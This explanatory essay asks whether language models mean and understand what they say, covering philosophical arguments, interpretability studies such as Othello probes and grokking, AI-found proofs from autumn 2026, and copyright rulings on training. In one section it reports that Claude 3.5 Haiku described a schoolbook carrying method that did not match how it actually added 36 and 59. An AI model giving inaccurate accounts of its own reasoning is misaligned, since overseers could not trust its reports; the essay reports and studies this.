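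Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. The octopus has had access only to the form, so they argue that it cannot learn the meaning, however many messages it intercepts. They expected it to fail when something new came up. If an islander wrote that a bear was attacking and asked how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus would not know what to say.

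Language models now answer questions of this kind sensibly, so failure in new situations is no longer good evidence that they lack meaning. The comparison with the octopus was always uneven, though, because models are trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks. The claim that form alone can never yield meaning does not depend on such failures, but it applies less directly to current models, because many are trained on images as well as text, and reinforcement learning adds feedback on their answers. Bender and Koller allowed that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from data that pairs texts with questions and answers.

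A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a phrase that became much more famous than the octopus. "Stochastic" means involving chance. Their paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), was mostly about the costs and biases of large models. It used the phrase because a model puts together forms of language from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". On this view, the text seems coherent because readers are used to assuming that somebody meant something by it.

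The phrase combines a description of how models produce text with a claim about meaning. The description, like Gopnik's comparison with libraries, fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning. Even where the description fits, the claim about meaning does not follow from it. A process that works with probabilities could still have states that are about things, and ruling that out would require a separate argument.

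### Meaning as a place in a network

One reply to the octopus argument is that meaning need not come from outside language. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a concept's meaning lies largely in how it relates to other concepts. Someone who understands "and" will infer both "it is cold" and "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet", and will infer the combined sentence from the two separate ones. Nothing in the world is called "and", so the word has nothing to connect to except inferences like these. On this view, if a model's inner states are related to one another as a person's concepts are, the model has captured at least part of the meaning of those concepts.

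*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) replies that even "and" needs more than the right structure to have its meaning. An electrical circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on has the same structure, but it does not express the thought that two things are true. The structure means "and" only if what it joins already has meaning.

The difficulty is greater for words that refer to something. "North", "east", "south" and "west" are each a quarter turn clockwise from the one before, and north is opposite south. If "north" meant east, "east" meant south, and so on round the compass, all these relations would still hold, so they cannot determine which direction "north" refers to. Adding more words narrows the options. "The sun rises in the east" rules out the rotated meanings, but only if "sun" and "rises" already have their usual meanings.

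Coelho Mollo and Millière draw a similar conclusion from an experiment with colours. Researchers gave GPT-3 the numerical codes that computers use for some named colours, and it was then good at giving the codes for others. The relations between its colour words evidently matched those between the colours. But almost any structure matches many things, so Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that matching can contribute to reference but is not sufficient for it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that the match arises because people's use of words to refer to things leaves traces in how the words relate to one another, and training turns these traces into stable relations between numbers.

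### Borrowing a word's reference

Most people who talk about Aristotle know him only through what others have written. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that these people can still refer to him, because a chain of speakers connects their use of his name back to him. On this view, known as externalism, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a language model's words may refer to things in the world. Suppose that Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Her claim is false, since Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. She did not need to meet him or know anything true about him. A model also gets the name from people who used it for Peano.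 The hist​ory of how people used the words in its training text makes them more than shapes, and may be enough for the model's word to refer to him too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires an intention. As Kripke remarked, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that intentions matter for ordinary words too. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Most people would say that her statement was false, although the words fit the scene, so what she meant must have helped determine what she said. In their view, a language model has no such intentions, and its sentences have only the "ersatz" meaning that readers give them, as if an ant had traced letters in the sand.

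Intentions are less decisive when people misspeak. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* discusses a doctor who accidentally says something they did not mean. If a doctor says "fifty" but meant "fifteen", the word still means fifty in English, and the nurse who hears it may act on it. So words can have a meaning their speaker did not intend, though a defender of intentions can answer that the doctor at least intended to speak English.

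Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model has nothing that could play the role of Sita's intention, because it assigns "bat" the same vector for both kinds of bat. The vector is the same only at the first layer. In later layers, attention makes it differ depending on whether "bat" follows "cricket" or "vampire", and this difference affects what the model writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not require intentions to be conscious or deliberate. On their account, Sita has one if her concept of the animal explains her choice of word. A model's state after "vampire" plays a somewhat similar role, if that state is about an animal at all.

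They give another argument against the idea that a model preserves meaning as a photocopier does. They imagine a community whose texts match ours letter for letter but mean something completely different. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours, so its training cannot have been sensitive to meaning. An externalist can accept that the parameters would be the same. Putnam imagined a planet where a different liquid fills the lakes and people call it "water". A person there could match someone on Earth in every inner detail and still mean a different liquid by the word. Identical inner states therefore do not rule out meaning, but the externalist still has to explain what makes an inner state a representation at all, since most effects do not represent their causes.

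### How learning could make a state about something

Tree rings indicate a tree's age, but they do not represent it the way a belief does, because they cannot be mistaken. If a tree grows two rings in one year and we misjudge its age, the mistake is ours. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that an indicator becomes a representation when it acquires the job of indicating something, and that learning can give it this job.

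Suppose a young jay has a brain state that occurs when it sees orange wings with black veins, which usually belong to monarch butterflies where it lives. The jay eats a monarch, which is poisonous, and gets sick. From then on, the same brain state makes it turn away. Learning has given the state control over the jay's behaviour because of what the state indicates. On Dretske's view, the state now has the job of indicating monarchs and is therefore about them. It can also be wrong, because it fails at this job when it makes the jay refuse a harmless butterfly with similar wings.

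Theories that explain meaning by function in this way are called teleosemantic. In others, such as Ruth Millikan's, evolution can also assign functions, but Dretske thought beliefs require learning by the individual. In a thermostat, a metal strip controls the heating because it bends with the temperature. But an engineer chose the strip for this purpose, so any meaning it has is derived from the engineer's purpose.

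On this view, it matters a great deal whether training is more like the jay's learning or the engineer's wiring. The man in Searle's room receives a finished rulebook, and the story leaves out how the rules came about. If Dretske is right, whether the symbols mean anything could depend on that history.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a model's inner states meaning. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions. An inner state must carry information about something in the world, and a selection process must have given the state the function of carrying that information. They think text can satisfy the first condition indirectly. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said, but their thoughts are still about uranium. For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning. When developers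 reward a model for accurate answers, this selects states whose information helps it get the facts right.

They claim only that such states are about something, not that the model understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding is worth if it doesn't bring understanding, and whether models could do just as well without it. On the teleosemantic account, the information in a grounded state at least helps explain the model's success, but this is much less than people usually mean by understanding.

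### Does training do the same job?

Even a very small model can satisfy Dretske's recipe. Suppose a heater's output is ax₁ + bx₂, where x₁ measures how cold the room is and x₂ measures how bright it is. The training data records how much heat was needed on various days, which did not depend on brightness. Gradient descent raises a and leaves b near zero. x₁ now controls the heater because of what it indicates, just as the jay's brain state controls the jay. If the temperature sensor sticks, x₁ misrepresents the temperature.

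A reader who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog summary of the paper made a similar point, noting that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers until their inner states guide them successfully. One can accept that a trained heater has states about temperature, since this does not credit it with a mind. But then original intentionality is very common, and finding it in a language model is not much of a discovery. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd needs to add a condition, such as that the system has needs of its own or has many states that work together in reasoning. Training a model does not automatically give it needs of its own.

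Engineers choose the data and the loss, but this does not show that the jobs a network's states acquire are borrowed from the engineers, because the same argument would apply to trained animals. A police trainer decides that a dog should find explosives and rewards it for doing so, but the dog's recognition of the smell is still its own. The trainer does not know which brain cells are involved, let alone connect them to the dog's behaviour, and engineers are usually in the same position with the inner states of a neural network. Dennett argued that even human intentionality is derived, because natural selection gave our states their jobs. If so, having a designer does not distinguish machines from people. However, a dog wants its reward, and nobody has shown that a model wants a lower loss.

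It is harder to establish what a model's states have the function of indicating. Frogs snap at small dark pellets as well as flies, and philosophers disagree about whether the state that triggers the snap is about flies, food or small dark moving things. For a pretrained model, the corresponding question is whether its states indicate facts about the world or what people write about it. Many writers say that Napoleon was unusually short, though he was about average height for his time. A model lowers its loss on their texts by predicting "short", so pretraining favours states that track what people write where it differs from the facts.

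Rewards based on people's preferences only partly change this, because they reward what seems true to the people judging. The argument is stronger where success depends directly on the facts, whatever anyone believes, as when a program has to pass tests or a robot has to pick up a cup. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement. Dretske's account therefore supports original meaning better for a model's states about computer code or cups than for its states about Napoleon, which could plausibly be about what people have written instead.

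Whether we call training "learning" does not by itself affect this argument. Gradient descent gives some states more influence because of the information they carry, and Dretske's account requires something like this. Someone who denies that training is learning because a model has no purposes can still argue, from that lack of purposes, that its states have no functions of their own.

Dretske's account also has an odd consequence, which Donald Davidson illustrated in 1987 by imagining that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of him. If a faulty disk happened to produce a file with exactly the same parameters as a trained language model, both models would give the same answers, so Dennett would credit them with the same beliefs. On Dretske's view, only the trained model's states could be about anything, because the other's have no history. The only way to tell the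 models apart would be to find out where each file came from, since their answers and parameters would be identical.

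## Do language models understand what they say?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state inside a model can be about something even if the model understands nothing. Understanding is harder to test for, because people expect different things of someone who understands. When a child is learning fractions, one teacher may be satisfied if the child answers that a half plus a quarter is three quarters. Another may want her to use the idea consistently, and will worry if she then says that a quarter of a cake is more than a third because four is more than three. A psychologist may ask whether her answers come from an inner model of the subject, such as a picture of a whole cut into parts, or from sums she has memorized. A philosopher may also want her to be aware of her own reasons, so that she can say truthfully how she reached an answer.

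People who disagree about whether language models understand what they say often have different standards for understanding. Searle granted that the man in the Chinese Room gives perfect answers but denied that he understands them, so more right answers would not have changed his mind. Others hold that understanding requires conscious experience, which nobody knows how to detect in a machine. But researchers can test whether a model uses a concept consistently, whether it contains something like a model of its subject, and whether it correctly describes how it reached an answer. Since 2022 they have run all three kinds of test, often by examining the numbers inside the model.

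### A board inside the network

In the board game Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Knowing which moves are legal therefore requires keeping track of colours all over the board.

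For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of Othello moves, such as "F5, D6, C3". The lists did not mention a board, colours or rules. After training on the larger of two collections, over 20 million games that a program had generated by picking legal moves at random, the move the model rated most likely was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions. Memorised games cannot explain this, because when the researchers left out every game with one particular opening move, about a quarter of the total, the resulting model still almost always chose legal moves in games that began that way.

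The researchers then trained a probe, a second, small model that predicts what is on each square from the numbers inside the first model. It got about 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for a probe of an untrained network.

But a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To test for this, the researchers changed the model's inner numbers until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour, then let the model continue. Its predictions now fitted the altered board. Measured against that board, its predicted legal moves contained about 2.7 errors on average without the change and about 0.1 with it. The method even worked for boards that can never arise in a real game, so the model could not have been recalling similar positions from its training.

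At first, only complicated probes could find the board in the network's inner state. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that simple probes had failed because they looked for black and white, while the network stores each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These categories suit the task because the same rules apply to both players. Simple probes worked when they looked for these categories, and adding a suitable list of numbers to the inner state could change a disc's owner in the network's representation of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiments to seven language models of different designs and found that they had learned similar features of the board.

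These results are good evidence against the idea that predicting symbols from other symbols can never produce a model of what the symbols describe. Like the octopus in Bender and Koller's story, the network had access only to the messages. But its world had 64 squares, and every message obeyed the rules. People's sentences about the real world are often vague or false, so we cannot assume that a large model represents, say, family law as well as the network represented its board.

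### From memorising to adding

The Othello experiments show what a network contains after training. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, tracks how a network developed an internal method during training. The network learned to add hours as on a clock, where seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock. This clock had 113 hours, so 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 113 + 13. There are 12,769 such sums, and the researchers trained a very small network on about 30 per cent of them. It received each number as an arbitrary token, with nothing to indicate that 56 comes after 55.

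The network soon got all of its training sums right and nearly all the others wrong, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it on the same sums, and thousands of rounds later its accuracy on the others rose sharply to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

By taking the finished network apart, Nanda and colleagues found out how it adds. It turns each number into an angle. On a dial with 113 marks, 55 is 55/113 of a full turn and 71 is 71/113. Both turns together make 126/113, which leaves the pointer at 13. To combine the turns, the network uses a rule from school trigonometry:

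cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Although nobody gave it any trigonometry, the network has stored the cosine and sine of each number's angle, so it only needs to multiply them and combine the results. It then gives the highest score to the answer whose angle fits best. Neighbouring answers have almost the same angle on a single dial, which would make mistakes likely, so the network uses several dials that turn at different speeds. Answers that are close together on one dial are then far apart on another.

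The change was less sudden than it appeared from the test scores. At each stage of training, the researchers removed either the part of the calculation that used the dials or everything else, and measured the loss again. The dials had been improving for thousands of rounds while the scores on new sums hardly moved. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists three phases of training, called memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. During cleanup, training removes the memorised answers, because it also penalises large parameters and a general method can work with smaller ones than a table of thousands of sums. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, reports that this explanation correctly predicted a reverse effect, "ungrokking", in which a network that has found the general method can go back to memorising if its training continues with too few examples.

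*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the change a transition from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". If understanding means having an inner method that captures the principle behind the facts, the description seems fair. But the principle covers very little. The network cannot add on a clock with 114 hours or tell anyone that it is adding. Right answers also do not reveal which principle a network has found. According to *Clustering and Alignment*, some networks trained for the same task use a different method, which researchers named "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock".

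### Good predictions without the map

Sometimes a model performs well without having learned a coherent principle. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language models on taxi routes through Manhattan, each consisting of a start, a destination and a list of turns. The models nearly always produced legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' routes, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets. The researchers also forced the models onto detours, which a driver who knew the city would have been able to handle. Replacing about one turn in a hundred reduced the share of valid routes from nearly all to about two thirds.

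The training data probably explains much of this. Models trained on random walks through the city handled detours better than those trained on the shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where the network trained on random games passed their tests, while the one trained on championship games, in which good players avoid most possible positions, did badly. A model can reach a low loss without a full map if its training data never requires one.

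Vafa and a partly different group of colleagues then turned to planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on the orbits of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions extremely well. The orbits all followed from Newton's law, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses m₁ and m₂ and on the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

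If the model had used something like this law to make its predictions, a little extra training should have taught it to give the forces too. The researchers fine-tuned it on examples of forces, then had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. The formula was nonsensical, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. The researchers also gave examples of forces to three large language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None recovered the law from the numbers either, although all three could have written it down on request.

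The orbit model may still have understood something about planets. Johannes Kepler described their orbits accurately about 80 years before Newton published the law of gravitation, and few people would say he understood nothing. But Kepler's laws held for every planet, and the researchers found signs that their models relied on something narrower. In Othello, for instance, a model given a new task tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This fits its training, since two such boards call for the same prediction. It also qualifies Li's result, because a model can represent the board and use it to choose moves without using it for every task.

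The failures of the street and orbit models refute the common inference that a model which predicts something very well must have found the law behind it. They do not show what a current large model would do with either subject, because these models were small and the researchers trained them only for these studies.

### The right definition and the wrong use

Large models can also fail in a way that is easier to notice. In an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, explained this correctly, then completed a verse with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered no.

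Language models can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding" in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), after the painted village fronts that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The models misjudged whether something was an example more than a quarter of the time, while guessing would be wrong half the time. They also often rejected examples they had produced themselves.

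The researchers conclude that if models go wrong in ways no person would, exam questions prove much less about a model's understanding than about a pupil's. They reason that a teacher can judge from a few questions whether a pupil has understood something because pupils misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways, and good questions rule those out. Their conclusion seems right, and it applies to most of the human exams that AI companies cite in their announcements.

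The comparison with people is less clear-cut than the name "potemkin" suggests. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it, but still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The rhyming example looks unfamiliar because the model made the mistake even though it could both explain the rule and spot the mistake afterwards.

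All seven models came out by early 2025, and newer ones have since passed much harder tests of whether they can apply a definition. In a formal proof, for example, a model has to apply definitions correctly every time, or the proof-checking program will reject the proof. A model can discard failed attempts, so a finished proof does not show that it never makes mistakes. But the newer models can evidently do more with a mathematical definition than recite it. This is weaker evidence that they can apply concepts from poetry or psychology, where no program can check every line.

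### How Claude added 36 and 59

Someone can use a concept correctly and still be wrong about how they do it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, answered 36 + 59. They built an approximate copy of the model out of parts that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6 or a number near 60, and followed how these parts influenced one another. They then suppressed some of them in the real model to check that its outputs changed as expected.

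The model had used two paths at once. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which had to be 5 because 6 + 9 is 15. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and add the tens. No part of the traced calculation worked that way. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add by being trained to produce correct sums, and nothing in its training required the explanation to match the calculation.

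The model failed the philosopher's standard because it was not aware of its own reasons, but people often fail it too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but they said they had chosen for quality, and nobody mentioned position. However, someone adding on paper can truthfully say that they carried the 1. A model that writes out its working may also be able to report its steps truthfully, because the written steps become part of the input for the rest of its response. One would have to test in each case whether the answer depends on those steps.

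The tracing also turned up evidence for understanding. The part of the model that handled 6 + 9 was also active in very different texts, such as a citation of a scientific journal where adding the volume number to the year the journal began gives the year of publication. The model was applying the same piece of arithmetic wherever it was useful, which partly meets the standard of the teacher who wanted consistent use.

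### The proofs of autumn 2026

Most of these studies used small or superseded models. The most striking evidence about recent ones comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, and *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains it as the claim that prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the 1970s. On 4 December, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Its model had found a space that one can stretch into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere without tearing, but not without creasing.

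Each result has a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several such checkers on the Riemann proof within a day.

VP ≠ VNP is the easiest of the three to explain in full. A square table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. For a larger table, one picks a number from each row without using any column twice, multiplies these numbers, and does the same for every other possible choice (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, 2026). The permanent is the sum of all the products. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products.

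A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 quintillion such products, but the determinant can be found without computing them all. Adding a multiple of one row to another does not change the determinant, so one can first turn most of the table into zeros and then finish with a few thousand operations in total. This method does not work for the permanent, which lacks the minus signs, and even the best known methods for the permanent take about twice as much work for each added row. In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method that only adds and multiplies can compute the permanent in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of the number of rows, such as its square or cube.

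Proving this requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so no number of examples would be enough. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that both proofs compress the problem in a highly nontrivial way and then finish with diagonalisation, "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used that trick in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite decimal. For any list, one can construct a decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it cannot be on the list.

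### Do models only recombine their training text?

Language models have written proofs that no earlier text contained, so they do more than stitch together passages they have read. They also could not have produced these proofs by writing whatever sounds plausible. According to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), the Lean version of Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof has about 73,000 lines, and Lean would have rejected it for a single invalid step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the point ironically in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), then had to explain to indignant readers that it was a joke.

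The claim may instead mean that models only combine ideas that people already had, and the case for this version is stronger. Diagonalisation is an old idea, and OpenAI's second argument against the Poincaré conjecture follows a research programme developed by Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, as Morrison was delighted to find (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). But most mathematicians also work by combining known ideas. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch mocked the double standard when he wrote that AI, unlike most mathematicians, is "merely combining known ideas and writing up the proofs badly", then added that he was kidding (*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, 2026). Some specialists see more than recombination. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge considers the VP ≠ VNP result far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously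 had, according to 张 (*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 2026).

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but warned against reading too much into it. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. That is a fair description of the Riemann proof, though Alpöge has written that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". It is a less accurate description of the VP ≠ VNP proof, which Anthropic released on 23 November, the day after Marcus's article appeared. Faisal reports that, according to the company, Claude discovered the result and wrote both the paper and the formal proof, while Anthropic's researchers helped to improve the presentation.

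Marcus also compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, as a feat of "brute force" that did not carry over to much else. The comparison is a weak account of how the proof came about. A chess program can list and try every legal move in a position, usually a few dozen, whereas a mathematician can write down infinitely many true statements at any point in a proof, nearly all of them useless. Lean can check steps and fill in routine ones, but the model did much of the work of proposing steps worth checking.

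Marcus's remark about whether this success carries over to other fields is stronger. Lean reliably checks each proof a model attempts, and Marcus notes that it comes with a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had already formalised. Medicine and business have nothing similar. The proofs are therefore good evidence that models understand mathematics, in the sense of using its concepts correctly in new and difficult cases, but they are not evidence that the same models understand a contract or a patient's symptoms equally well.

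### A proof that nobody understands yet

Many mathematicians have a different complaint, which is that they can't understand the Riemann proof. It consists of 17 million lines of code, and Alpöge released no paper to explain it. He first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, and Marcus repeated the figure, but Alpöge later admitted that it was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

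The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, they write, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true and could pass them on. In their view, a formal proof that no mathematician can follow establishes that the theorem is true but leaves out much of what mathematicians want from a proof. They may well be right about what mathematics is for, but their argument concerns what people get out of the proof. It does not follow that the model had no grasp of the ideas, since a writer can understand a subject brilliantly and still produce an unreadable manuscript.

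A better test is whether a model can explain a proof, simplify it and answer questions about it. Mathematicians have relied on models to do this since October, when OpenAI released a proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist. These would have been exceptions to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and number theorists had spent decades trying to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Ben Green of the University of Oxford worked out a much simpler version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and said that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, used AI models to shorten a version to three pages. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales seldom reads AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the big picture, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks it questions when he gets stuck, much as he would with a human author.

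If a student could do all this, her examiners would readily say that she understood the proof. Mancoridis and colleagues would object that such exams were designed for people. That objection is weaker here because the questions came from experts who were stuck on particular steps and used the answers to write their own proofs. An explanation that only sounded right would soon have proved useless to them.

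These conversations cannot show how the model found the proof. Anthropic published a trace of a model's inner workings as it added 36 and 59, but nobody has published one for research of this kind. Kerr may get a clear and correct explanation of why a theorem is true that has little to do with how the model arrived at it, just as the explanation about carrying the 1 had little to do with how the model got 95.

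## Does it matter in court whether training is learning?

A student can borrow a book from a library, learn its facts and something of its style, and then write a competing book without needing the author's permission or owing the author anything. AI companies argue that their models do much the same. In its public reply to a lawsuit by The New York Times, OpenAI says it trained its models "to learn concepts" and apply them to new problems. Authors and publishers answer that the companies copied their works to build competing products.

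A great deal of money depends on who is right. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works. They want damages for each one, which could come to about $8 billion at the ordinary legal minimum of $750 a work.

### Fair use

American courts decide these cases mostly under fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors:

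1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copied work (a novel gets more protection than a list of facts)
3. how much of the work the copier took
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it has a new purpose and does not just replace the original. In 2023, the Supreme Court made this harder to show in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince. A commercial use with much the same purpose as the original now usually counts against the copier, unless there is another justification for the copying.

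The comparison with a student could help AI companies under two of the fair use factors. If a model learns from books to write something different, the use of those books looks transformative. And if authors have no claim against students who grow up to compete with them, perhaps they have none against a model either. But a student who reads a book doesn't copy it, so she doesn't need fair use, whereas training a model starts with copying the whole text by downloading or scanning it.

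### Schoolchildren and superhuman speed

The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, rejected the comparison between training and human learning in a May 2025 report. It wrote that "the analogy rests on a faulty premise", because fair use does not excuse everything people do to learn. A student, for example, could not copy all the books in a library for her own education. The Office added that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training starts from perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale. It also rejected the claim that training makes no use of an author's expression, since models pick up how writers choose and arrange their words. The Office did not conclude that all training is unlawful, and courts do not have to follow its advice.

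Six weeks later, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco took nearly the opposite view. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, several authors had sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books. Alsup compared the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer" and held that the training was fair use. The authors feared a flood of competing books, but he thought this was like complaining about "training schoolchildren to write well". They had not claimed that Claude's answers copied their books, and he said that such a claim would be a different case.

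Anthropic still lost on one point. It had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use, whatever the company later did with them. He did not object to the company buying printed books and scanning them. This distinction fits his comparison with readers, who may have to pay for a book before they can learn from it.

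The company then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, says the settlement was approved in July 2026 and treats it as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That comparison is misleading because Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training, and the remaining claims concerned how the company got the books.

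Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case about Meta's Llama models. He also found the training highly transformative, but he called Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren an "inapt analogy". In his view, teaching children to write "is not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time. Even if none of those works copies a particular book, they could crowd it out of the market. He thought this "market dilution" would often defeat a claim of fair use.

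Meta still won, because the thirteen authors had hardly any evidence that Llama had diluted the market for their books. Chhabria wrote that his decision did not establish that Meta's conduct was lawful. The two judges disagreed about the comparison, but each ruled for the AI company on training.

### The government's view

On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The government uses such statements to give its opinion in cases where it is not a party. According to the copyright scholar Sag, in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, the department says that OpenAI's models use the copied works "to learn and act on statistical patterns in written text". It argues that building a model serves a different kind of purpose from the copied articles, which are meant to entertain or educate readers.

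This argument uses the word "learn" but depends on training being different from reading, so comparing the model with a student would weaken it. Publishers sell textbooks to educate people. If a model took in a textbook just as a pupil does, the company would be using the book for the same purpose it is sold for, and under the Warhol decision that would count against the company.

Much of the statement is about policy. Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* the government's view that "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage. ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026) quotes in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* the government's warning that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees. These may be good reasons to change the law, but they don't depend on whether training is like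 learning. The statement also doesn't seem to have been the settled position of the whole government, since Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that it surprised key agencies. Sag, who agrees with most of it, notes that the judge is free to ignore it.

### A search engine that learned from headnotes

Four weeks later, a US appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that closed in 2021, had built a search engine, not a chatbot, that answered legal questions with passages from public court opinions. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, accused Ross of training the search engine on Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of the points of law in an opinion.

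Ross had hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on headnotes. The software learned from these examples which passages answer which questions. It never showed users a headnote or wrote text of its own.

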